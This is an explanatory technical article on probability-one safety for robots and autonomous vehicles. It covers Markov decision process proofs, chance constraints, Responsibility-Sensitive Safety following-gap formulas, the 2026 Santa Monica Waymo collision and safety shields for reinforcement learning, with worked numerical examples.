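# Safety with probability one in robots and vehicles: how it is proved, enforced and checked

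## What safe with probability one means

Safety with probability one requires that a machine acting under uncertainty have exactly zero probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Mathematicians say that an event of probability one happens "almost surely", so the requirement is also called almost-sure safety. Researchers in control theory, formal verification and reinforcement learning (training a controller by trial, error and reward) study it, mostly for robots and self-driving vehicles. Other safety requirements tolerate a small amount of harm and differ in how they measure it.

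### A robot beside a staircase

A hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward. It can be in four states: the pharmacy, a landing at the top of a staircase, the ward, and the stairwell, which is the unsafe state. In the pharmacy it has two actions. The short way always takes it to the landing. The long way leads through a fire door that is open with probability 0.25. If the door is open, the robot reaches the ward, and otherwise it is still in the pharmacy at the next step. On the landing its only action is to cross. It reaches the ward with probability 0.9999, but with probability 0.0001 a wheel slips and it falls into the stairwell. The robot always returns safely from the ward to the pharmacy, but it can never leave the stairwell.

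This is a Markov decision process, or MDP: a model with states, actions and, for each action in each state, the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability. Write $U$ for the set of unsafe states, $s_t$ for the state after $t$ steps, and $P_\pi$ for probabilities when the robot follows policy $\pi$. Almost-sure safety is then the condition

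$$P_\pi(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t \ge 0) = 0.$$

A policy that always takes the long way meets this requirement, but one that takes the short way even once in a million trips does not. The safe policy is slower, since the long way takes four steps on average and the short way two. More generally, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) notes that probability-one constraints usually lower the reward a policy can earn.

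### Surely and almost surely

A robot is surely safe if no run that the model permits contains an unsafe state, however improbable the run. In a finite MDP, the same policies are surely safe and almost surely safe. If a permitted run reaches an unsafe state, it does so after a finite number of steps. Each step is a change of state with positive probability, and the product of these probabilities is also positive, so the robot has a positive probability of reaching the unsafe state.

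The argument depends on harm happening at a finite step, so it fails for goals that a run can miss only by going on forever. On the long way, the robot reaches the ward almost surely, meaning with probability one, but not surely, because a run in which the door is shut every time is possible even though it has probability zero.

Safety is limit-sure when designers can push the risk as close to zero as they like, even if no policy makes it exactly zero. In finite MDPs, sure, almost-sure and limit-sure safety coincide, a known result that appears in *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (2013). *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) proves the same equivalence in a harder setting, where a team of controllers without a common source of random numbers faces an opponent. To see why it holds for an MDP, suppose the model has $n$ states and every possible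 transition has probability at least $\rho$. From a state where no policy is almost surely safe, every action has some possible transition that brings the system a step nearer to harm, and harm is at most $n$ such steps away. The risk is therefore at least $\rho^n$ under any policy. From the landing, the lowest risk any policy can achieve is 1 in 10,000.

Whether a policy can achieve almost-sure safety therefore depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities, as *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) also notes. An engineer needs to establish only whether a wheel can slip, not how often it does. This also makes the requirement strict, because the short way still fails if the chance of a slip drops from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a trillion. If the model omits the slip, the analysis will wrongly find the short way safe.

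Engineers often model disturbances to physical machines as Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve and has no maximum size. If such noise pushes on a system whose position must stay within fixed bounds, no controller can keep it there with probability one, even when the designer knows the dynamics exactly. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) addresses this case by permitting a small probability of crossing the bounds over the whole trajectory. A claim that a moving machine is safe with probability one therefore usually depends on the disturbances having a hard limit, which someone has to justify.

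### Expected cost and chance constraints

Most work in safe reinforcement learning uses a weaker requirement than safety with probability one. One of the most popular formulations in the survey by Wachi and colleagues limits expected cost. The designer assigns a cost to each unsafe step and requires the total cost per run, averaged over all runs, to stay below a threshold. A chance constraint instead limits the probability of harm, for example by requiring that at most 1 run in 1,000 contain an unsafe state.

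Two policies can have the same expected number of unsafe steps but very different probabilities of harm. Suppose policy A spends exactly one step in an unsafe state on every run, while policy B spends 1,000 steps there on one run in 1,000 and none on the others. Both average one unsafe step per run, but the probability of harm is 1 under policy A and 0.001 under policy B.

The probability of any violation is never more than the expected number of violations, so a designer who holds the expected number below 0.001 also satisfies the chance constraint, but rules out some policies that would have satisfied it. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, took this route with a humanoid robot and a small drone. They also showed that the guarantee weakens, possibly by a lot, when the sum gives less weight to later steps, as reinforcement learning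 usually does. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a run of 500 decisions (ten seconds at the humanoid's 50 decisions a second), their formula gives a guarantee of only about 30 in 1,000 from a limit meant to secure 1 in 1,000, unless the designer tightens the limit. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, make the expected count exactly equal to the probability by counting only the first violation in each run, since a run has either one first violation or none.

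The differences between these constraints disappear when the threshold is zero. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) study an MDP with a damage signal that equals 1 on a harmful step and 0 otherwise. They show that three conditions are equivalent: with probability one, no damage ever occurs; the expected total damage is zero; and the probability of damage is zero at every step. The first two are equivalent because a total that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero on all runs except a set of probability zero. A designer could therefore in principle express almost-sure safety as an expected-cost limit with a threshold of zero. In practice, learning algorithms estimate the expected cost from sampled runs, and a sample average of zero does not establish that the expected cost is zero.

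"Almost surely" sometimes has a weaker meaning. Some methods guarantee with probability one that the total cost of a run stays under a budget, a constraint that Wachi and colleagues list as a separate formulation. If the budget is above zero, a policy can satisfy this constraint and still do some harm on every run.

### Why the horizon matters

A chance constraint needs a horizon, the stretch of time it covers, before it can serve as a requirement. On the short way, the courier robot falls on 1 delivery in 10,000, which is within a limit of 1 in 1,000. The probability of at least one fall is still just under that limit over ten deliveries, but exceeds it over eleven. If the deliveries never stop, the robot eventually falls with probability one, because the probability of surviving $n$ deliveries is $0.9999^n$, which tends to zero. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) therefore uses a bound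 on risk with a fixed part and a part that grows with time, so that a designer can state a limit per task or per million steps.

Vehicles decide much more often than a courier robot sets out. Suppose a vehicle has a one-in-a-billion risk of a violation at each decision, takes ten decisions a second, and drives 3,000 hours a year. The expected number of violations per vehicle-year is

$$10^{-9} \times 10 \times 3{,}600 \times 3{,}000 = 0.108,$$

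or about 11 for every 100 vehicle-years. A fleet of 3,000 such vehicles would have about 324 a year. The sum does not assume that violations are independent, since expected counts add up regardless, though they might cluster in a few vehicles or on a few bad days. It does depend on the decision rate. At the 100 decisions a second of the drone that Mestres and colleagues flew, the same risk per decision would give more than one expected violation in 3,000 hours.

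The risk in this example is invented, but the fleet size and driving hours are realistic. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) puts the robotaxi company's fleet at about 4,000 cars in October 2026, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports 50 million miles a quarter. That is roughly 50,000 miles per car per year, or 3,000 hours at an average of 17 miles an hour. At a risk of one in a billion per decision, 4,000 cars would have 432 violations a year and 20,000 cars would have 2,160.

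A positive risk can stay small over an unlimited horizon only if, as Cordiano and colleagues state, the probability that the first violation happens at step $t$ falls fast enough as $t$ grows. Their example is a system whose deviations from a resting point shrink geometrically on average. A car that meets new traffic every morning is not much like such a system. If the risk per decision is constant and above zero, failure is certain over an unlimited horizon, which is the main reason to require zero risk.

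### The probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

The evidence for a claim such as "the probability of a fall is zero" can be strong or weak, and confidence is how strongly the evidence supports the claim. Confidence is separate from the probability stated in the claim, but people often confuse the two.

Aleatory uncertainty comes from random variation, such as whether a wheel slips on today's crossing. Epistemic uncertainty comes from imperfect knowledge, such as when engineers may not fully know whether the wheel can slip at all. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) defines both terms and gives a likely reason they are confused, which is that the mathematics of the two kinds of probability is identical. A single theorem can involve both. Castellano and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, their learning algorithm has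 identified every unsafe action after a stated number of trials. The algorithm learns a probability-one property, and $1-\delta$ measures how far to trust that the learning is complete. More trials reduce $\delta$, but never to zero.

The distinction has large practical effects, as Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, show for aviation. The requirement there is that no catastrophic failure be expected in the entire life of all aircraft of one type, which may mean $10^8$ to $10^9$ flights. Let $p$ be the confidence that the software has no dangerous fault, and $q$ the probability that it fails on a given flight if it does have one. The probability of surviving $n$ flights is

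$$p + (1-p)(1-q)^n.$$

Two programs can be equally likely to fail on a single flight but have very different chances of surviving many flights. Assessors are 99% confident that the first program has no dangerous fault, and if they are wrong it fails on one flight in a million. The second certainly has a fault and fails on one flight in 100 million. Both have a probability of $10^{-8}$ of failing on a single flight. Over 100 million flights, the first survives with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.37. The first term of the formula does not shrink as $n$ grows, so over many flights strong evidence that a program has no dangerous fault improves its chance of survival far more than a low failure rate does.

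*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that a claim of zero failure probability can't be supported for self-driving software, because the software relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. The paper therefore assumes a failure probability per mile above zero and aims for "safe enough". This objection is hard to answer for a whole driving system. It is weaker against a small component that only blocks dangerous actions, where a claim of zero is more likely to be credible.

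Data alone never gives complete confidence that a system is safe. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that has driven 200 scenarios in summer without failure. The worst-case confidence that it fails in at most 1 scenario in 1,000, a much weaker claim than a failure probability of zero, is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the previous winter raises this confidence to about 0.899, where it levels off because the assessors' prior beliefs limit it.

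A mathematical proof can do better, but only for the model and only if the proof is correct. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (2023) refuted published probability-one guarantees for one family of barrier functions, which are functions of the state meant to certify that a system stays in a safe set. Even when a calculation is correct, there can be doubt about whether it applies, so *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for structuring safety arguments, separates the uncertainty from a limited number of tests from doubts about the reliability model itself.

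### Where the evidence comes from

Engineers support a safety claim in three ways: proof on a model, enforcement at run time, and testing. A proof covers every run that the model permits. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes model checking, in which a program explores all of these runs and either confirms the requirement or returns a run that breaks it. Enforcement puts a component between the policy and the motors to block or replace dangerous actions. The proof then has to cover that component and the model it relies on, instead of a large learned policy. Testing runs the machine itself or a simulation of it. Deliberate searches for failures are good at exposing bugs, but a search that finds none is much weaker evidence than a proof.

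A guarantee proved for an MDP may not hold in the machine that engineers deploy, and it is unclear whether anyone can verify that it does. The humanoid and drone policies that Mestres and colleagues trained in simulation worked on the real robots, but the team reports that the training did not meet some conditions of its own theorems, including the required number of sampled runs. Those theorems only bound the risk. A guarantee of zero risk is easier to break, because one possible transition missing from the model is enough to make it false. The courier robot's four states do not include a wet floor, a visitor on the landing or a camera error that classifies the top stair as carpet.

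## Writing a requirement that a machine can meet

The requirement "never enter an unsafe state" has no definite meaning until a designer specifies which event is unsafe, how long the requirement must hold, in what conditions the machine will work, and what other people may do around it. For example, the courier robot's model doesn't include a wet floor or a visitor on the landing, and someone has to decide whether the requirement should cover them.

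The unsafe event could be a fall down the stairs, a collision with a person, or any contact at all, though a robot forbidden all contact will not get far along a busy corridor. A short horizon can mislead, because a car can meet a requirement to avoid collisions for the next five seconds while heading for a wall six seconds away. With a short horizon, the machine must therefore also end in a safe set, which is a set of states from which some policy can keep the system out of unsafe states forever.

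The conditions make up the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which designers intend the system to work. A narrow domain makes proof easier. For example, if a car never drives on ice, designers don't have to prove that it is safe there. But the car must then detect when it is leaving the domain and have a safe response if something like a sudden frost forces it out.

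The last choice, what other people may do, settles whether any policy can meet the requirement at all.

### Why "never collide" has no solution

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 3 m ahead of a car that can brake at 8 m/s². From speed $v$ the car needs $v^2/(2 \times 8)$ metres to stop, so it avoids contact only if

$$v \le \sqrt{2 \times 8 \times 3} \approx 6.9 \text{ m/s},$$

or about 15.5 mph. That figure allows no time to react. With a delay of half a second the limit drops to 4 m/s (9 mph), because the car uses up 2 m before the brakes act and 1 m afterwards. Swerving might help, but only if the space beside the car is empty.

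A moving car always needs some distance to stop, and if a person may step out anywhere, they may step out within that distance. A stationary car is not guaranteed to be safe either, since another driver can run into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car with traffic on every side. Its driver cannot prevent the others from hitting it, and a car that always avoided that position could not use a highway with more than two lanes.

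Such behaviour makes a probability-one requirement impossible to meet, even if a pedestrian steps out only once in a billion trips. The designer can assume that other people will not do certain things, which removes the corresponding transitions from the model, or choose a different unsafe event. Most of the usual repairs do both.

### The Santa Monica collision

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car with nobody aboard struck a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board published its preliminary findings in March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five cars were queuing at a stop sign. The child got out of the last one, went towards its front, and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in the opposite direction.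 It braked but hit the child near the car's front-right headlight. The child reported minor injuries.

The road was dry and the weather was clear. The speed limit was 25 mph, and the crash happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph stretch. The board did not give the impact speed, the distance at which the child came into view or a probable cause. Its findings are therefore not enough to run the stopping calculation or to conclude that a slower car would have stopped in time.

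Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the speed at contact as below 6 mph. It also cites the company's own model, in which a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car struck with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation five days after the crash. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the investigation is examining whether the car used "appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. That question is mostly about how the car was driving before the child appeared. Unlike the accident board, the agency says the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. A rule to slow down beside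 double-parked vehicles would cover the scene the agency describes, but not the queue in the board's account.

Waymo defends the outcome by pointing to how hard the car hit, while the regulator is asking how the car drove before the collision, and a car could pass either test and fail the other.

### Being at rest before contact

Roboticists call a machine passively safe if it is always at rest by the time anything touches it. Something can still hit the machine, but the machine's own motion does not add to the harm.

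Suppose a robot moves at speed $v$, takes time $\tau$ to react and brakes at $b$, and people approach at up to speed $w$. While the robot is stopping, a person can cover $w(\tau + v/b)$. The robot therefore needs a clear distance of at least

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} + w\left(\tau + \frac{v}{b}\right).$$

If the courier robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and brakes at 2 m/s², and people approach at no more than 2 m/s, it needs 1.55 m to stop before contact. The person covers 1.2 m of that. At 0.5 m/s the robot needs only 0.81 m, so it can approach a blind corner safely if it slows down enough.

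This requirement still needs an assumption about people, because no distance is enough if $w$ has no limit. Passive safety also does not protect a visitor who walks into the stationary robot, and a machine that stops can itself be a hazard, for instance in a fast traffic lane.

Such a requirement is much more restrictive on roads. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car at 30 m/s needs 45 m to stop even when braking at 10 m/s², and note that highway drivers commonly leave much less. A driver who wanted to be sure of stopping for a stationary car hidden by the vehicle ahead would have to drop far back. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a study funded by the chipmaker Intel, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) say that town traffic would come to a standstill if drivers treated every parked car as hiding a child about to run out at the worst moment.

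### Limiting the speed and force of contact

Collaborative robots work beside people without a fence, so contact is expected, and safety standards limit its force and pressure. The limits differ by body part because a hand can tolerate more than a face. The unsafe event is then a contact that exceeds the force or pressure limit for the body part touched.

A simple model turns a force limit into a speed limit. Treat the body as a spring of stiffness $k$. When a robot with moving mass $m_r$ meets a body part with effective mass $m_h$, the energy available to compress the spring depends on the combined mass $m = m_r m_h/(m_r + m_h)$. Setting $\tfrac12 m v^2$ equal to the energy in the spring at the greatest permitted force $F$, which is $F^2/(2k)$, gives

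$$v_{\max} = \frac{F}{\sqrt{mk}}.$$

If, for illustration, the force limit on the chest is 280 N, the stiffness is 25,000 N/m and the effective body mass is 40 kg, an arm with 10 kg of moving mass may travel at up to about 0.63 m/s, and one with 2 kg at up to about 1.3 m/s. The same limit would hold a two-tonne car to 0.28 m/s, well below walking pace, so this repair suits light machines. A carmaker can reduce impact speed, as Waymo says its car did, but cannot keep the force of a collision within this limit at any useful speed.

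This requirement does not assume that people will keep out of the way, but it permits bumps, perhaps many of them. It does assume something about how fast people move, because $v$ is the speed at which the person and the robot meet. It also depends on details that the spring model leaves out. A robot holding a knife can meet a force limit and still cut someone, and a hand caught between the arm and a table cannot recoil.

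### Never causing a collision

For cars, the best-known fix is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. It is based on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care in acts that could harm others. RSS is meant to guarantee that a car never causes a collision, because it always responds properly when a situation becomes dangerous, though the car may still be involved in one. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts the model to driving functions that run outside the car.

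The promise is feasible because it concerns the car's own conduct. Another driver can hit the car but cannot make it respond improperly.

RSS has five rules in plain language: do not hit a car from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way when others have not given it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The mathematics then makes "careful" exact. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

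$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\tau + \tfrac12 a\tau^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\tau)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right\}.$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\tau$ is the rear car's response time. The formula describes a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes at $B$, the hardest braking possible for it in the model. The rear car accelerates at $a$ for the whole response time and only then brakes at $b$, the minimum braking required of it. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

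With both cars at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 3 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and front braking of 8 m/s², the rear car covers 10.4 m while responding and reaches 21.5 m/s. It needs another 57.8 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m, so the safe gap is about 43 m. Other braking values give very different gaps:

| Rear car's braking (m/s²) | Front car's braking (m/s²) | Safe gap (m) |
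|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 43 |
| 4 | 10 | 48 |
| 4 | no limit | 68 |
| 8 | 8 | 14 |

In the third row, the rear car has to treat the front car as if it had already stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that traffic could not flow normally if cars drove this way.

A car that keeps the safe gap does not have to brake. If the gap becomes too small, the car must be braking at $b$ or harder within the response time, and must continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it never hits the car ahead is by induction over time. No collision can happen while the gap is safe. When the gap first becomes unsafe, it is still just large enough for the required braking to prevent a collision. Once the gap is safe again, the argument repeats, so the proof covers an unlimited time horizon. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models the car-following rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover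 for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions, and proves that no collisions occur in that model.

The guarantee holds in every case that meets its assumptions, which is stronger than holding with probability one, but it does not apply when an assumption fails. For example, if a designer assumes the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and sets a gap of 43 m, and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car can be 5 m short of the room it needs to stop and hit the front car at about 6.3 m/s (14 mph).

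Koopman and colleagues found that the formula can also fail when the rear car has stronger braking than the front car, a case its proof does not cover. The formula compares only the places where the two cars finally stop. If the first row's values are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, it gives a safe gap of zero. The rear car needs about 2.4 m, because it is faster than the front car for a moment after it starts braking. With a smaller gap, it would hit the front car before reaching its calculated stopping point. Koopman and colleagues add a term for this case.

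If everyone followed RSS and stayed within its assumptions, there would be no collisions, a result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call utopia. Real traffic falls short of this. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) compares recorded traffic with a computed safe distance that allows one second for reaction. German drivers were too close about 8% of the time, and in both German and Chinese data about one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. A car that follows RSS will therefore often be in a dangerous situation that someone else created. It must then restore the gap, and take evasive action if it can do so safely, but it may still crash without violating RSS.

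This is a loss for passengers, who care about whether they are hit as well as who was to blame. RSS can also assign blame wrongly. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that it does so when a vehicle helps other road users by departing from the prescribed response.

### Who picks the values

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the parameters, since these determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about the others. Regulators can also set a gap directly. United Nations rules for automated lane keeping require a gap of about 1.6 seconds, or 27 m, at 60 km/h. At that speed, the RSS formula gives about 33 m with the values in the table's first row.

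The industry standard IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions about other road users that a designer must consider in each scenario, according to *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the IEEE page of the group that wrote it. Separate guidance on finding values for these assumptions came out in 2024. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee that the overall system is safe.

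Filling in the numbers from a small sample of real traffic can give dangerous answers. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) used nearly three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h, and took the largest value observed as the bound on reasonably foreseeable behaviour. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the vehicle in front never braked harder than about 2.0 m/s², which is a gentle stop. With that figure in the 20 m/s example, the RSS formula would give a gap of zero, and the corrected version would give about 2 m instead of 43 m. The measurement may be accurate for those three hours, but it is little guide to how hard a vehicle brakes in an emergency stop, which is the event the gap is there for.

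Critics say this kind of model hides risk in its parameters. Koopman and colleagues write that setting bounds at "worst" cases that hold only most of the time "simply buries the problem". They doubt that any fixed limit on the front car's braking holds for every car on the road, because owners fit better tyres and brakes, and a car that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes could stop it. If there is even a tiny chance of such a stop when the car behind is too close to avoid a crash, the risk is not zero.

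Supporters reply that drivers make assumptions about each other anyway, and that RSS makes them explicit. An auditor can look up the figure of 8 m/s² and ask for the evidence. A learned driving policy also depends on assumptions about how hard other cars brake, but they are spread across the weights of a network, where nobody can read them. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the RSS parameters as the way a society sets its balance between safety and usefulness, and suggests adjusting them to local expectations.

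The reply is partly right, but making a number visible improves safety only if someone checks it. The reply works best for quantities that engineers can measure many times, such as braking.

Weather and road surface make a single value hard to justify. Koopman and colleagues calculate safe gaps for two cars at 25 m/s across a wide range of braking abilities, and get results from 1.4 m to 727 m. The longest gap is for a rear car on ice behind a front car with excellent grip, and would be impractical on a dry summer road. The researchers propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, such as flat dry highway or a hill with patches of ice, and proving safety within each one using that region's own bounds. The car may still misidentify the region it is in, which can cause a crash, but engineers can estimate that uncertainty separately from the proof.

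A child hidden behind a parked car is harder to deal with, because no physical limit stops the child from running out. The original RSS paper lets a car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not dart into its path, by limiting the speed it must expect of hidden road users. That limit can vary with the place, the rules of priority and other conditions. A regulator could set it higher beside a school at drop-off time, and cars would have to slow down there. Koopman and colleagues likewise suggest that a car should expect a child to follow a ball that rolls into the street. NHTSA's question about appropriate caution in Santa Monica is therefore about what a car may assume about children it cannot see, and answering it means choosing how slowly cars should have to drive past a school.

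## Proving the requirement on a known finite model

If a designer has settled what counts as unsafe and what other people may do, and has a finite MDP that describes the machine correctly, a short procedure finds every state from which some policy is almost surely safe. As in the example of the courier robot's staircase, the procedure requires only the possible transitions, not their probabilities.

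Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, turn this into a formula. For each action $a$ in state $s$, they define a budget $k(s,a)$, the largest number of harmful steps that could follow if the controller chooses as well as possible from then on:

$$k(s,a) = \max_{s':\, p(s'\mid s,a) > 0}\left[d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k(s',a')\right].$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the transition can do damage and 0 if it cannot. The formula takes the worst possible next state and then the best action available there. An action is almost surely safe if its budget is zero. The budgets depend on the probabilities only through the condition $p > 0$, so a model with the right possible transitions gives the right budgets even if all its positive probabilities are wrong.

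### Finding the largest safe set

The procedure has four steps:

1. Remove every unsafe state.
2. Remove every action that has a possible transition to a removed state.
3. Remove every state that has no action left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The remaining states form the largest safe set. Each has at least one action that leads only to states in the set, so a controller can stay there forever. From a removed state, every action has some chance of leading to a state removed earlier, so no policy is almost surely safe from there, even one that uses memory or random choices.

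The procedure always finishes because a finite model has a limited number of states and actions to remove. If the program keeps a list of the transitions into each state, it handles each transition once, so the running time is proportional to the number of transitions.

### A robot approaching a junction

A delivery robot drives from one junction to the next. At each junction it can drive fast, which causes a skid with probability 0.001, or slowly, which never causes one. One skid in ten ends in a collision.

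| State | Action | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Drive fast | Clear 0.999, skid 0.001 |
| Approach | Drive slowly | Clear 1 |
| Skid | Steer out of it | Clear 0.9, collision 0.1 |
| Clear | Go to the next junction | Approach 1 |

The procedure first removes the collision state. It then removes the action of steering out of a skid, because that can lead to a collision. This leaves the skid state with no actions, so the procedure removes that state too. In the next round, it removes driving fast, because that can lead to a skid. The approach state remains because the robot can still drive slowly. Nothing else changes, so the safe set consists of the approach and clear states, and the robot must always drive slowly.

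Now suppose that driving slowly can also cause a skid, with probability $10^{-9}$. The procedure removes both driving actions, which leaves the approach state with no action, so it removes that state. It also removes the clear state, which leads only to the approach state, and the safe set is empty. A slow crossing has a collision risk of $10^{-10}$, a million times smaller than the $10^{-4}$ of a fast crossing, but neither is almost surely safe.

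If the robot can also wait at the junction without risk, the approach and clear states return to the safe set. But waiting is then the only action allowed there, so the robot never crosses. A designer therefore has to check whether the safe set is empty and also what the robot can still do inside it.

### Extra transitions and missing ones

Leaving a possible transition out of the list is more dangerous than including an impossible one. An extra transition can only make the procedure remove more states and actions. If the engineer lists a skid that slow driving can't cause, the robot loses a useful action, but any policy the procedure still allows is safe in reality. If slow driving can cause a skid and the engineer leaves it out, the procedure certifies a robot that will eventually crash.

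An engineer who is unsure whether an action can lead to a particular outcome should therefore include that outcome in the model. Adding extra actions for the controller has the opposite effect. If the model gives the robot an emergency stop that its brakes can't deliver, the computed safe set will include states that are not safe.

A reviewer of such a proof should spend most of their time on the events that the model treats as impossible. They should check whether anyone rounded a small probability to zero or assumed that an event was impossible because it never appeared in the data.

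### Building a shield

An engineer can use the safe set to build a shield, a component that blocks or replaces any action that would leave the set. For each state, the shield stores the actions that keep the system in the set and allows only those. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) used a shield to keep a learning system safe during and after training. The shield either gives the learner a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or checks its choice and replaces it if necessary. The safety proof holds regardless of how the learner works. A shield that replaces actions has to stay in place after training because the learner may still choose forbidden ones.

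Alshiekh and colleagues treat the environment as an opponent instead of a source of chance. They combine a model that tracks whether a run has broken the safety requirement with one that tracks what the environment can do. The result is a game in which the environment picks the next observation and the controller picks the next action. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes a safe state in such a game as one from which the controller can avoid breaking the requirement whatever the environment does. If the environment may choose any transition that has positive probability, the safe states are the same as those found by the procedure above.

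One example in the paper is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre a second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield doesn't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres if nothing flows out.

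The tank example also shows what can happen when the model is wrong. The game needs an outcome for cases where the environment does something the model rules out, and Alshiekh and colleagues count these as wins for the controller. This is reasonable mathematically, because the shield has to work only in environments that match the model. But a shield built exactly this way would allow any action after the first violation of the model, since every action would then count as winning. A real machine should instead respond to a violation with a fallback, such as stopping.

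### Why probabilistic shields promise less

When the safe set is empty, a classical shield has no actions to allow. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, argue that designers often can't assume almost-sure safety is achievable, and they compare the risks of different actions instead. Let $r(a)$ be the lowest probability of harm that the controller can achieve after taking action $a$, and let $r^*$ be the lowest such value among the actions available. Their shield allows $a$ if

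$$\delta\, r(a) \le r^*,$$

where the designer chooses $\delta$ between 0 and 1. At $\delta = 1$ the shield allows only the safest actions, and at $\delta = 0$ it allows everything.

For a single crossing of the junction, $r$ is $10^{-10}$ for driving slowly and $10^{-4}$ for driving fast. The shield therefore allows slow driving and blocks fast driving unless $\delta$ is at most $10^{-6}$. If the robot can also wait without risk, $r^*$ is zero, and the shield allows only waiting for any $\delta$ above zero. The rule is more permissive than a classical shield only where every action carries some risk.

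This kind of shield doesn't keep the total risk below a chosen limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the lowest achievable probability of harm is 0.1 and the controller has two opportunities to take a riskier action. Doing so once raises the probability to 0.19, and doing so twice raises it to 0.271. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0.5. The shield allows the riskier action each time, because 0.19 is less than twice 0.1, so the total can reach 0.271, which is over the limit.

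Heck and colleagues also prove that any shield for a risk limit between 0 and 1 must sometimes either let the risk exceed the limit or interfere with a policy that meets it. Suppose a machine moves to state A or state B with equal probability. Each state offers a harmless action and one that always causes harm, and the limit is 0.5. A policy that causes harm in only one of the states meets the limit, but a policy that causes harm in both does not. When the machine is in A, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in B. If it allows the harmful action in both states, the risk can reach 1, and if it blocks the action in either state, it interferes with a policy that met the limit. The problem disappears when the limit is zero, because a policy that meets it never causes harm in either state. A classical shield is then always safe and never blocks a safe policy.

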